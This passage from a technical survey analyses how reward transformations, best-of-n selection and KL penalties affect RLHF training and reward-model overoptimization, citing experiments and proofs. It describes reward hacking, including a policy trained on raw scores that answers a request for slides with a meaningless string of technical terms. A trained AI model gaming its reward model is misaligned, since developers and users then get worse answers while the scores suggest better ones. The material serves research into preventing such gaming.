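The risk-seeking version produced more varied answers and gained more with 32 attempts than with one, but it also made occasional mistakes on easy problems. For the 7-billion-parameter model trained on DeepMath, 8% of problems went from never solved under GRPO to solved in up to 40% of attempts, while 3% moved the other way. Some methods designed for many attempts did better than the risk-seeking version with 32 attempts (up to 51.0% for that model) but worse with one.

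It is debatable whether attitude to risk explains these gains. If rewards are 0 or 1 and the success rate is p, the objective for a prompt becomes

(1/η) log[1 + p(exp(η) − 1)].

This is another increasing function of the success rate p, so its shape affects only trade-offs between prompts. It is concave, and at η = 2 a small improvement on a prompt the model almost never solves counts 7.4 times as much as one on a prompt it almost always solves. Because the logarithm is applied to each prompt's average, seeking risk within a prompt favors even success rates across prompts. Dong, Shi and colleagues likewise argue that with right-or-wrong rewards such methods mainly shift weight toward hard prompts. The results are useful evidence that this shift helps, but they provide little evidence about risk-seeking with graded scores.

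### Training for the best of k

Training can also favor occasional high scores directly by maximizing max@k, the expected highest score among k independent responses from the policy. When rewards are 1 for correct responses and 0 for incorrect ones, max@k is the probability that at least one of the k responses is correct. In the opening example, max@2 is 2 for the sure policy and 3.15 for the gamble, since at least one of the gamble's two draws scores 4.2 three-quarters of the time.

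Max@k weights scores by their rank among the policy's responses instead of applying a fixed function to each score. Doubling all the scores doubles the objective and leaves the attitude to risk unchanged, whereas under the exponential it doubles the effective η. Max@k is still cardinal because its objective is a weighted average of the scores.

*The Best of N Worlds* (Bagirov, Arkhipov and colleagues, 2025) shows that following the gradient of the expected highest score among k responses amounts to transforming the rewards. Each response in a sample of n receives the sum of the highest scores in all subsets of size k that contain it, divided by the total number of subsets of size k. For one sample each of A, B, C and D, where D scores 3 and k = 2, the new rewards are 1.00, 1.00, 1.17 and 1.50. A and B tie although B is better, because both are outscored in every pair except the one they form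 together, and that pair's highest score counts equally for both. In general, the k lowest-ranked responses always tie.

A 7-billion-parameter coding model was trained on 2,490 programming problems, with the share of tests passed as the reward. In a preliminary comparison using GRPO, this graded reward increased the share of problems solved in one attempt from 21.1% to 25.7%, while rewarding only programs that passed every test reduced it from 21.1% to 9.2%.

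On four of five benchmarks, their method scored higher on max@128 than four other methods that optimize for the best of several attempts, by up to 3.7 percentage points. Its advantage over ordinary training, which optimizes the average reward, is less clear. The table shows the average share of tests passed by a single program and by the best of 128.

| Training | LiveCodeBench, single | LiveCodeBench, best of 128 | CodeContests, single | CodeContests, best of 128 |
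|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.6% | 59.8% | 31.7% | 71.0% |
| Average reward, one pass | 34.3% | 60.8% | 40.1% | 70.1% |
| Average reward, four passes | 34.7% | 62.7% | 40.4% | 70.3% |
| Max@k, one pass | 33.8% | 61.6% | 37.0% | 71.8% |

After one pass through the data, max@k training gave slightly better results with 128 attempts and slightly worse ones with a single attempt, as its objective would suggest. But on LiveCodeBench, training longer on the average reward did better on both measures.

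Conditional value at risk, the average reward of the worst fraction α of responses, is the cautious counterpart of max@k. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a version of RLHF that maximizes it. With α = 0.5, the gamble is worth 0 and the sure score is worth 2. Like max@k, this measure depends on the sizes of the scores, but rescaling them doesn't change the attitude to risk.

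Caution can also take an ordinal form. *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (2026) uses first-order stochastic dominance, which requires the trained policy to be no more likely than the reference policy to exceed any given level of harm. Applying an increasing transformation to the harm scores does not change whether a policy meets this requirement. The drawback is that many pairs of policies cannot be ranked by this criterion. For example, neither the gamble nor the sure score dominates, because the gamble is more likely both to fall below 1 and to exceed 3.

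### Scores and the value of outcomes

Using a concave function for safety assumes that low-scoring outcomes are the ones to avoid. If the scores were von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities, they would already include the right attitude to risk. Maximizing their average would then be correct, and a concave transformation would make the policy too cautious.

Bradley–Terry scores instead measure how consistently annotators prefer one response to another. Suppose the three responses behind the sure score and the gamble answer a medical question. In one case, the response scoring 0 is dull but harmless, the one scoring 2 is adequate, and the one scoring 4.2 includes a diagnosis the others miss. The gamble is then probably worth taking, but the log-sigmoid transformation favors the sure score. In another case, the response scoring 0 recommends a fatal dose, and the one scoring 4.2 is just better written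 than the one scoring 2. The sure score is then the right choice, but maximizing the expected raw score favors the gamble. If annotators are equally consistent in both cases, the reward model learns the same three scores, and no function of those scores can distinguish the harmless response from the fatal one.

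## Effects on overoptimization

Errors in how a reward model ranks responses affect every method that uses its scores, while errors in the gaps between correctly ranked responses affect only cardinal methods. A strictly increasing transformation of the scores changes the gaps but preserves the order, so it can reduce errors in the gaps but not in the ranking. For example, if a worthless response has the highest score, it keeps that position after any such transformation, and with enough optimization, both ordinal and cardinal methods return it nearly every time.

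### When further optimization lowers quality

Let g(x, y) be the gold reward of a response. As β falls, the optimal policy for the KL-regularized objective moves further from the base policy. The derivative of its average gold reward with respect to 1/β is

Cov(g, r),

the covariance between gold reward and score among the responses the optimized policy now gives. Further optimization therefore helps as long as higher-scoring responses in that set tend to be better, and does harm once they tend to be worse. Best-of-n follows a similar rule. With continuous scores, the derivative with respect to n is Cov(g, log u), where u is the response's quantile under the base policy.

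If the reward model ranks all responses to a prompt correctly, neither covariance can be negative, however wrong the gaps are. Magnitude errors alone therefore can't lower the gold reward at the optimum for a single prompt. They can still move the policy further from the base policy than the gain in gold reward justifies. Suppose response D has a gold reward of 3, but the reward model gives it 6. At β = 1, the resulting policy has an average gold reward of 2.90, compared with 1.00 for the base policy, but its divergence from the base policy is 1.95. Subtracting the divergence penalty leaves 0.95, so the developer's own objective would have been slightly higher without optimization.

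Even when a reward model ranks responses perfectly, stopping training before the optimum can leave the policy with a lower average gold reward than it started with. Suppose a policy answers A 9% of the time, C 90% and D 1%. Their gold rewards are 0, 2 and 3, and the reward model scores A and C correctly but gives D a score of 100. The average score is 2.8, which is above C's score, so the policy gradient initially lowers C's logit. If each response has its own logit, the average gold reward falls at first and recovers only as D becomes common.

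A ranking error is worse because more optimization doesn't correct it. The table shows the average gold reward when the scores are 0, 1, 2 and 6, both if D's score of 6 is correct and if D's true value is −1.

| Method | D worth 6 | D worth −1 |
|---|---|---|
| Base policy | 1.30 | 0.60 |
| Best-of-2 | 2.11 | 0.78 |
| Best-of-4 | 3.11 | 0.70 |
| Best-of-16 | 5.26 | −0.45 |
| KL-regularized optimum, raw scores, β = 1 | 5.71 | −0.85 |
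| KL-regularized optimum, log-sigmoid with reference 2, β = 1 | 2.66 | 0.56 |

If D is worth −1, best-of-n first improves quality by avoiding A, then reduces it by increasingly selecting D instead of C. The log-sigmoid transformation prevents most of the damage, but it also gives up more than half of the gain if D is as good as its score. It limits optimization in both cases and cannot distinguish between them.

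### Overoptimization curves

The classic measurements come from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), which used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human annotators. The gold model labeled 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the higher-scoring response as preferred, so the labels recorded which response scored higher but not by how much. The researchers trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on most of these labels, then optimized GPT-3 policies against the proxies and tracked the gold model's reward.

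With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, the gain in gold reward closely followed

d(a − b·d) for best-of-n, and d(a − b·log d) for reinforcement learning,

where a and b are constants fitted separately for each method. Under the first formula, the gold reward peaks at d = a/(2b) and is back at its starting level at twice that distance, or four times the divergence. Under the second, it peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1), and the gain is gone at about 7.4 times the divergence. The best-of-n formula passed a real test, because the researchers chose it using data up to n = 1,000 and it then predicted results up to n = 60,000.

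Reinforcement learning used far more divergence than best-of-n for the same improvement. At equal proxy reward, the two methods' curves looked much more alike, and reinforcement learning peaked at a somewhat higher gold reward. Divergence is therefore a poor way to compare how hard two methods have optimized.

Adding a KL penalty did not improve the gold reward at a given KL divergence and only made training level off sooner, much like early stopping. The researchers warn that this result may be sensitive to training settings. If it holds more generally, a transformation that only weakens the reward relative to the penalty can prevent the gold reward from declining but can't raise its peak.

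Random noise alone does not explain the decline. Suppose the score is the gold reward plus independent noise, both normally distributed. The expected gold reward then rises with the score at a rate of

Var(g)/(Var(g) + Var(noise)).

If the gold reward and the proxy's error have equal variance, each extra point of proxy reward adds half a point of gold reward on average, so the gold reward lags behind the proxy but never falls. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* attributes the fall seen in experiments mainly to responses unlike the reward model's training data. For example, a reward model may learn from ordinary answers that longer is better, and keep rewarding length after it has stopped helping.

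Collecting new comparisons and retraining the reward model directly addresses such order errors. If a and b stay the same across rounds and the distances covered in each round sum to d, splitting the optimization into k equal rounds raises the final gold reward by b·d·log k.

Methods that never produce a numerical reward model also overoptimize. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) examined methods that, like DPO, train the policy directly on comparisons, and used win rates judged by GPT-4 in place of a gold reward. The reinforcement learning formula fitted well, with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. A quadratic in d, the shape of the best-of-n formula, fitted about equally well, so these data don't favor either formula.

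#### How much optimization the data can support

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, ask how far a developer should optimize with M comparisons. In their theoretical model, the gold rewards of all possible responses are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and a share p of these responses is suitable for any given prompt. No policy with an average divergence of at most K can then beat the base policy by more than

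σ√(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

The first limit comes from the divergence that selection requires. The best of N normal draws lies about σ√(2 log N) above the mean, and selecting it takes a divergence of roughly log N. The second limit comes from the data. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, of which about 2pM suit the prompt, and the developer knows nothing about the others. The sensible amount of divergence therefore grows only logarithmically with the number of comparisons.

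In this model, Aouad and colleagues construct policies that choose responses by rank alone and come within a constant factor of the limit, even if annotators make Bradley–Terry errors. These policies work because all responses have the same distribution of rewards, so a response's rank largely determines its expected reward. The model explains a plateau in gold reward better than a decline, because its proxy is the expected gold reward given the comparisons, and optimizing that proxy further never lowers the average gold reward.

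The experiments used a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion, trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For each proxy, Aouad and colleagues found the highest gold reward that best-of-n reached with up to 8,192 candidates. For the smallest proxies, a straight line in √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in this peak across ten training set sizes M, compared with 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. But log M explained 99.0%, and it fit slightly better than √(log M) when the labels were noisy. The results are therefore strong evidence that the peak grows very slowly with M, but weaker evidence for the exact formula.

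A repeat of the analysis used exponential tilting, which gives each of the 8,192 sampled responses a weight proportional to exp(r/β). The peaks followed the same pattern, with √(log M) explaining 99.1% of the variation for the smallest proxies. Tilting uses the magnitude of the rewards, whereas best-of-n uses only their order, but this apparently made little difference to how the peak depends on the amount of data.

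This check involved no policy training. Reweighting a fixed pool can only favor responses that the base policy already produced, and the divergence from the pool can't exceed log 8,192, or about 9.0. Reinforcement learning can reach responses that would never appear in such a sample.

### Heavy-tailed errors

Very rare responses matter most if the reward model makes its largest errors on them. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that a KL penalty may then offer no protection. Scores are heavy-tailed if the probability of a score above t shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of t. If the base policy's scores are heavy-tailed, some policies achieve an arbitrarily high average score at an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the base policy.

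The proof constructs one. Take a high threshold t and raise the probability of a score above t to c/t, leaving the relative probabilities on each side of the threshold unchanged. These responses add at least about t × c/t = c to the average score. The extra divergence is roughly

(c/t) log[(c/t)/P(score > t)].

For a heavy-tailed distribution, the logarithm grows more slowly than t, so the divergence goes to zero as t rises. The constant c can be arbitrarily large.

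If scores exceed t with probability 1/t³, raising the probability of a score above 1,000 from one in a billion to 1% adds about 15 points to the average, with a divergence of 0.15. Raising the probability of a score above one million to 0.001% also adds about 15 points, but with a divergence of only 0.0003. If scores instead exceed t with probability exp(−t), raising the probability of a score above 1,000 to 1% adds about 10 points, with a divergence of about 9.9.

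The policy with the threshold of one million behaves like the base policy 99.999% of the time, so if the enormous scores are errors, its real quality is almost unchanged. Kwa and colleagues call this outcome catastrophic Goodhart, after the law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. They prove that such policies exist, but not that training finds them. They think the divergence is more likely to grow along with the reward during training.

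Weakening the KL penalty provably raises average quality without limit if errors in the learned reward are independent of quality, both errors and quality are light-tailed, and quality has no upper limit.

Independence between error and quality is essential, as one of their examples shows. Quality has a standard normal distribution. The score is exact for responses more than one standard deviation from the mean, and includes normal noise with mean zero and variance 4 for the rest. The score is therefore correct on average at every level of quality. But nearly all extremely high scores belong to mediocre responses with large positive errors, so selecting for ever higher scores brings the average quality of the selected responses back to zero.

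#### What a bound on the reward changes

Bounding the reward of each response prevents a policy from greatly raising its average reward with little KL divergence. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, Pinsker's inequality limits the gain in average reward to √(KL/2), which is about 0.012 at a divergence of 0.0003. Quantile rewards and the centered sigmoid both have this protection.

The bound must apply to each response's reward before averaging. Kwa and colleagues point out that applying a sigmoid to the average reward would make matters worse. Rare, enormous scores could bring the sigmoid's output close to its upper limit, and optimization would then favor reducing the policy's divergence to almost nothing.

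Bounding the reward doesn't change which responses rank highest. Kwa and colleagues also analyze a policy that keeps only responses with scores above a threshold. If the errors are independent of quality and have a sufficiently heavier tail than quality does, then as the threshold rises, the average quality of the selected responses returns to the base policy's average. A developer could set the same threshold as a percentile, so this failure also affects ordinal selection.

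Bounding rewards can introduce new errors when the real values are heavy-tailed. Kwa and colleagues give the example of an agent that trades stocks. If the developer clips the agent's profits and losses, it has no incentive to avoid a ruinous loss more than a large one.

Existing reward models probably don't have such heavy tails. Kwa and colleagues scored 16,000 responses from a Llama chat model with a 7-billion-parameter reward model and found an approximately normal distribution. They also searched for token sequences with unusually high scores. Producing the highest-scoring one 1% of the time would raise the average score by only about 0.02, at a divergence of about 13. The search covered a tiny fraction of possible texts, but its results make heavy tails an unlikely explanation for ordinary overoptimization. Kwa and colleagues instead suspect that errors and quality are dependent, a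 problem that bounding the reward doesn't remove.

### Transformations compared under PPO

In the 2026 revision of their paper, Fu and colleagues compared several transformations by training a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model with PPO for one pass through about 33,000 examples. DeepSeek-V3 judged the results. The win rates are length-corrected and measured against the starting model on AlpacaEval 2.0. MT-Bench is a chat benchmark scored from 0 to 10.

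| Reward | Win rate | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 50.0% | 4.6 |
| Raw score | 0.1% | 1.9 |
| Divided by running standard deviation, after subtracting the mean | 0.03% | 1.5 |
| Clipped at one running standard deviation from the mean | 0.0% | 1.3 |
| Log-sigmoid | 47.6% | 4.8 |
| Min-max rescaling | 67.0% | 4.9 |
| Centered sigmoid | 70.8% | 5.1 |

The failures include clear order errors. When a user asked for presentation slides about computer chips in aerospace, a policy trained on raw scores answered with a meaningless string of technical terms. If the reward model ranks such text above a sensible answer, the centered sigmoid can't reverse that order. It can only make the extra reward too small to justify the divergence.

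Reward scale may explain much of the difference. Min-max rescaling subtracts the lowest score seen so far and divides by the range. At any given moment this is a positive affine transformation, so it preserves the relative sizes of the gaps between scores. But dividing by a range of 20 points has the same effect on the optimum as raising β from 0.005, the value in these experiments, to 0.1. Fu and colleagues found separately that raising β from 0.01 to 0.1 with raw scores lowered the proxy reward and improved the win rate.

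Dividing by the standard deviation is also affine, and it failed completely. This fits the same explanation. The range of several thousand normally distributed scores is seven or eight times their standard deviation, so min-max rescaling would leave the reward much weaker relative to the penalty than dividing by the standard deviation does. Clipping failed even though it limits the reward at each moment, probably because its limits move with the running mean and so rise as scores rise.

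The centered sigmoid also weakens the reward. Its slope is at most 1/4, so the KL penalty becomes at least four times as strong relative to small changes in score. For a response 4 points above the reference, it becomes 57 times as strong. A fairer test of the curve's shape would tune β for each reward and compare policies at equal divergence. Wang and colleagues did this in their experiments and found that the log-sigmoid transformation beat raw scores. The log-sigmoid may have done worse here because β was not tuned this way.

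Scale is unlikely to be the full explanation. When Fu and colleagues continued training for a second pass, win rates declined under min-max rescaling but stayed high under the centered sigmoid. The sigmoid becomes almost flat once responses score well above the reference, whereas min-max rescaling always gives more reward for a higher score. The sigmoid also begins to flatten at about the point where the reward model becomes less reliable. The model's predicted preference over the reference matched DeepSeek-V3's judgments fairly well up to about 80%, or 1.4 points above the reference.

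#### Other algorithms and models

Fu and colleagues attribute much of the benefit to steadier training of PPO's value function. The effect was smaller in the experiments with GRPO, which has no value function. But GRPO also cancels the scale of rewards, so these results don't show whether the benefit comes from steadier training or from changes in reward scale.

When trained with GRPO on Anthropic's helpfulness data, the 2-billion-parameter Gemma model stayed stable with or without the centered sigmoid transformation. For Llama 3.1 8B, the win rate with raw scores fell from about 68% to 52% as the proxy reward rose. With the centered sigmoid, it fell only to about 62%. Since GRPO cancels out the scale of the rewards, this is some evidence that the sigmoid's shape helps. DPO reached about 74%, higher than GRPO with or without the transformation.

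Qwen3-4B showed no benefit from the centered sigmoid. Under PPO, it improved gradually with either reward and never collapsed. Under GRPO, its final win rate was about 84% with raw scores and 81% with the centered sigmoid. Fu and colleagues suggest that the model's earlier training in reasoning made it less sensitive to the choice of reward.

Even where the centered sigmoid prevented a collapse, it had only a limited effect on the win rate of the best checkpoint. Its main advantage is that training produces good checkpoints for longer, so a developer doesn't have to stop at exactly the right moment. Finding that moment would require repeated evaluations by people or a trusted judge. The final win rates in the table therefore overstate how much the centered sigmoid would improve a carefully monitored run.

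### Quantile rewards

Balashankar and colleagues found that quantile rewards reduced reward hacking, and they attribute part of the improvement in ordinary win rates to this reduction. They explain that with quantile rewards, the reward model only has to order responses correctly.

Saturation may be just as important. If the base policy's scores are normally distributed, moving from one to two standard deviations above the mean raises a response's quantile by 0.14, while moving from three to four raises it by only 0.001. A quantile estimated from 100 reference responses stops rising once a response outscores them all. The policy then gains nothing from the extreme scores where reward models are least reliable.

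This protection depends on comparing responses with a fixed policy. GOPO's ranks are also bounded, but the best response in each group is reinforced just as strongly however far training has gone. The protection also depends on the function applied to the quantile. With exp(10u), which is steepest at the highest quantiles, more of the incentive to seek high scores remains.

### Overoptimization in best-of-n

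Best-of-n returns the same response after any order-preserving transformation of a single reward model's scores, so to reduce overoptimization a developer has to draw fewer candidates, improve the reward model or stop always choosing the top-ranked response.

Rare errors in the reward model become more dangerous as n grows in best-of-n sampling. Suppose the base policy gives a bad response once in 1,000 samples and the reward model wrongly ranks it first. Best-of-10 returns it 1% of the time, but best-of-1,000 returns it 63% of the time. The error would barely show up in a test on randomly sampled responses.

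Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, turn this into a general limit. They measure a reward model by ε², its mean squared error on the base policy's responses, and a target policy by its coverage coefficient

C = Σ π(y | x)²/π₀(y | x).

Huang and colleagues prove that for any selection method, some rewards consistent with a mean squared error of ε² leave it at least √(Cε²)/4 below a target policy whose coverage coefficient is at most C. For a policy that always gives one response, the coverage coefficient is 1 divided by that response's base probability. If C = 100 and the typical error ε is 0.1, the unavoidable shortfall is 0.25. More computation can't remove it, because the reward model doesn't contain the necessary information.

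Best-of-n can achieve the best possible guarantee with a well-chosen n, but only if no response is much more likely under the target policy than under the base policy. Under the weaker and more realistic condition that C is small, it can fall short of the best possible guarantee for every n. In both cases, best-of-n performs worse when n is too large.

#### Pessimistic selection

The remedy Huang and colleagues propose, InferenceTimePessimism, uses rejection sampling to approximate a policy with a different penalty. In place of the KL divergence, it penalizes the χ² divergence, which equals C − 1. If the penalty is β/2 times this divergence, setting the derivative to zero gives

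π(y | x) = π₀(y | x) max(0, r(x, y) − λ)/β,

where λ makes the probabilities sum to 1. A response's probability thus grows linearly with its score instead of exponentially. At β = 1, D gets 55% if it scores 6 and 30% if it scores 3, compared with 94% and 43% under the KL penalty.

The difference is far greater for rare errors. In the earlier example, response E has a base probability of one in a million and an inflated score of 20. The χ² version produces E 0.002% of the time, compared with 99% under the KL penalty. A χ² penalty also blocks the heavy-tail construction if the scores have finite variance, because the gain in average score can't exceed their standard deviation times the square root of the χ² divergence.

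Huang and colleagues prove that their method matches the limit up to constant factors and that its guarantee doesn't worsen as the number of candidates grows. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, best-of-n's accuracy rose at first and then fell, while the new method kept its gains. The new method's average proxy reward stopped rising at a level set by the penalty.

InferenceTimePessimism is cardinal because it uses the gaps between scores to determine how strongly to favor the top-scoring response. Soft best-of-n does the same in a simpler way, whereas best-of-n ignores the gaps and always picks the top-scoring response. InferenceTimePessimism also requires the developer to choose the strength of its penalty, which means estimating how reliable the scores are.

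#### Choosing how hard to select

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) keeps selection by rank but adjusts its strength. It proves that, under certain conditions, selecting too strongly on an imperfect proxy inevitably reduces quality, and it introduces two tools.

Best-of-Poisson makes the number of candidates random. If it is 1 plus a Poisson variable with mean μ, averaging the best-of-n density over n gives a response at quantile u the density

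(1 + μu) exp(μ(u − 1)).

Apart from the factor 1 + μu, this is the exponential tilting that maximizes the average quantile reward under a KL penalty. The paper proves that the remaining difference in KL divergence is negligible for uniformly distributed rewards. Best-of-Poisson is therefore an ordinal alternative to soft best-of-n, with the same kind of continuous control.

The second tool, HedgeTune, searches for the setting at which true quality peaks. For best-of-n, the peak is where the covariance between gold reward and log u reaches zero. In the paper's experiments, hedging this way clearly outperformed standard best-of-n with little extra computation. A developer needs some measure of true quality to find the peak, such as human ratings of a sample of responses, because the proxy's ranking alone doesn't show where it stops being accurate.
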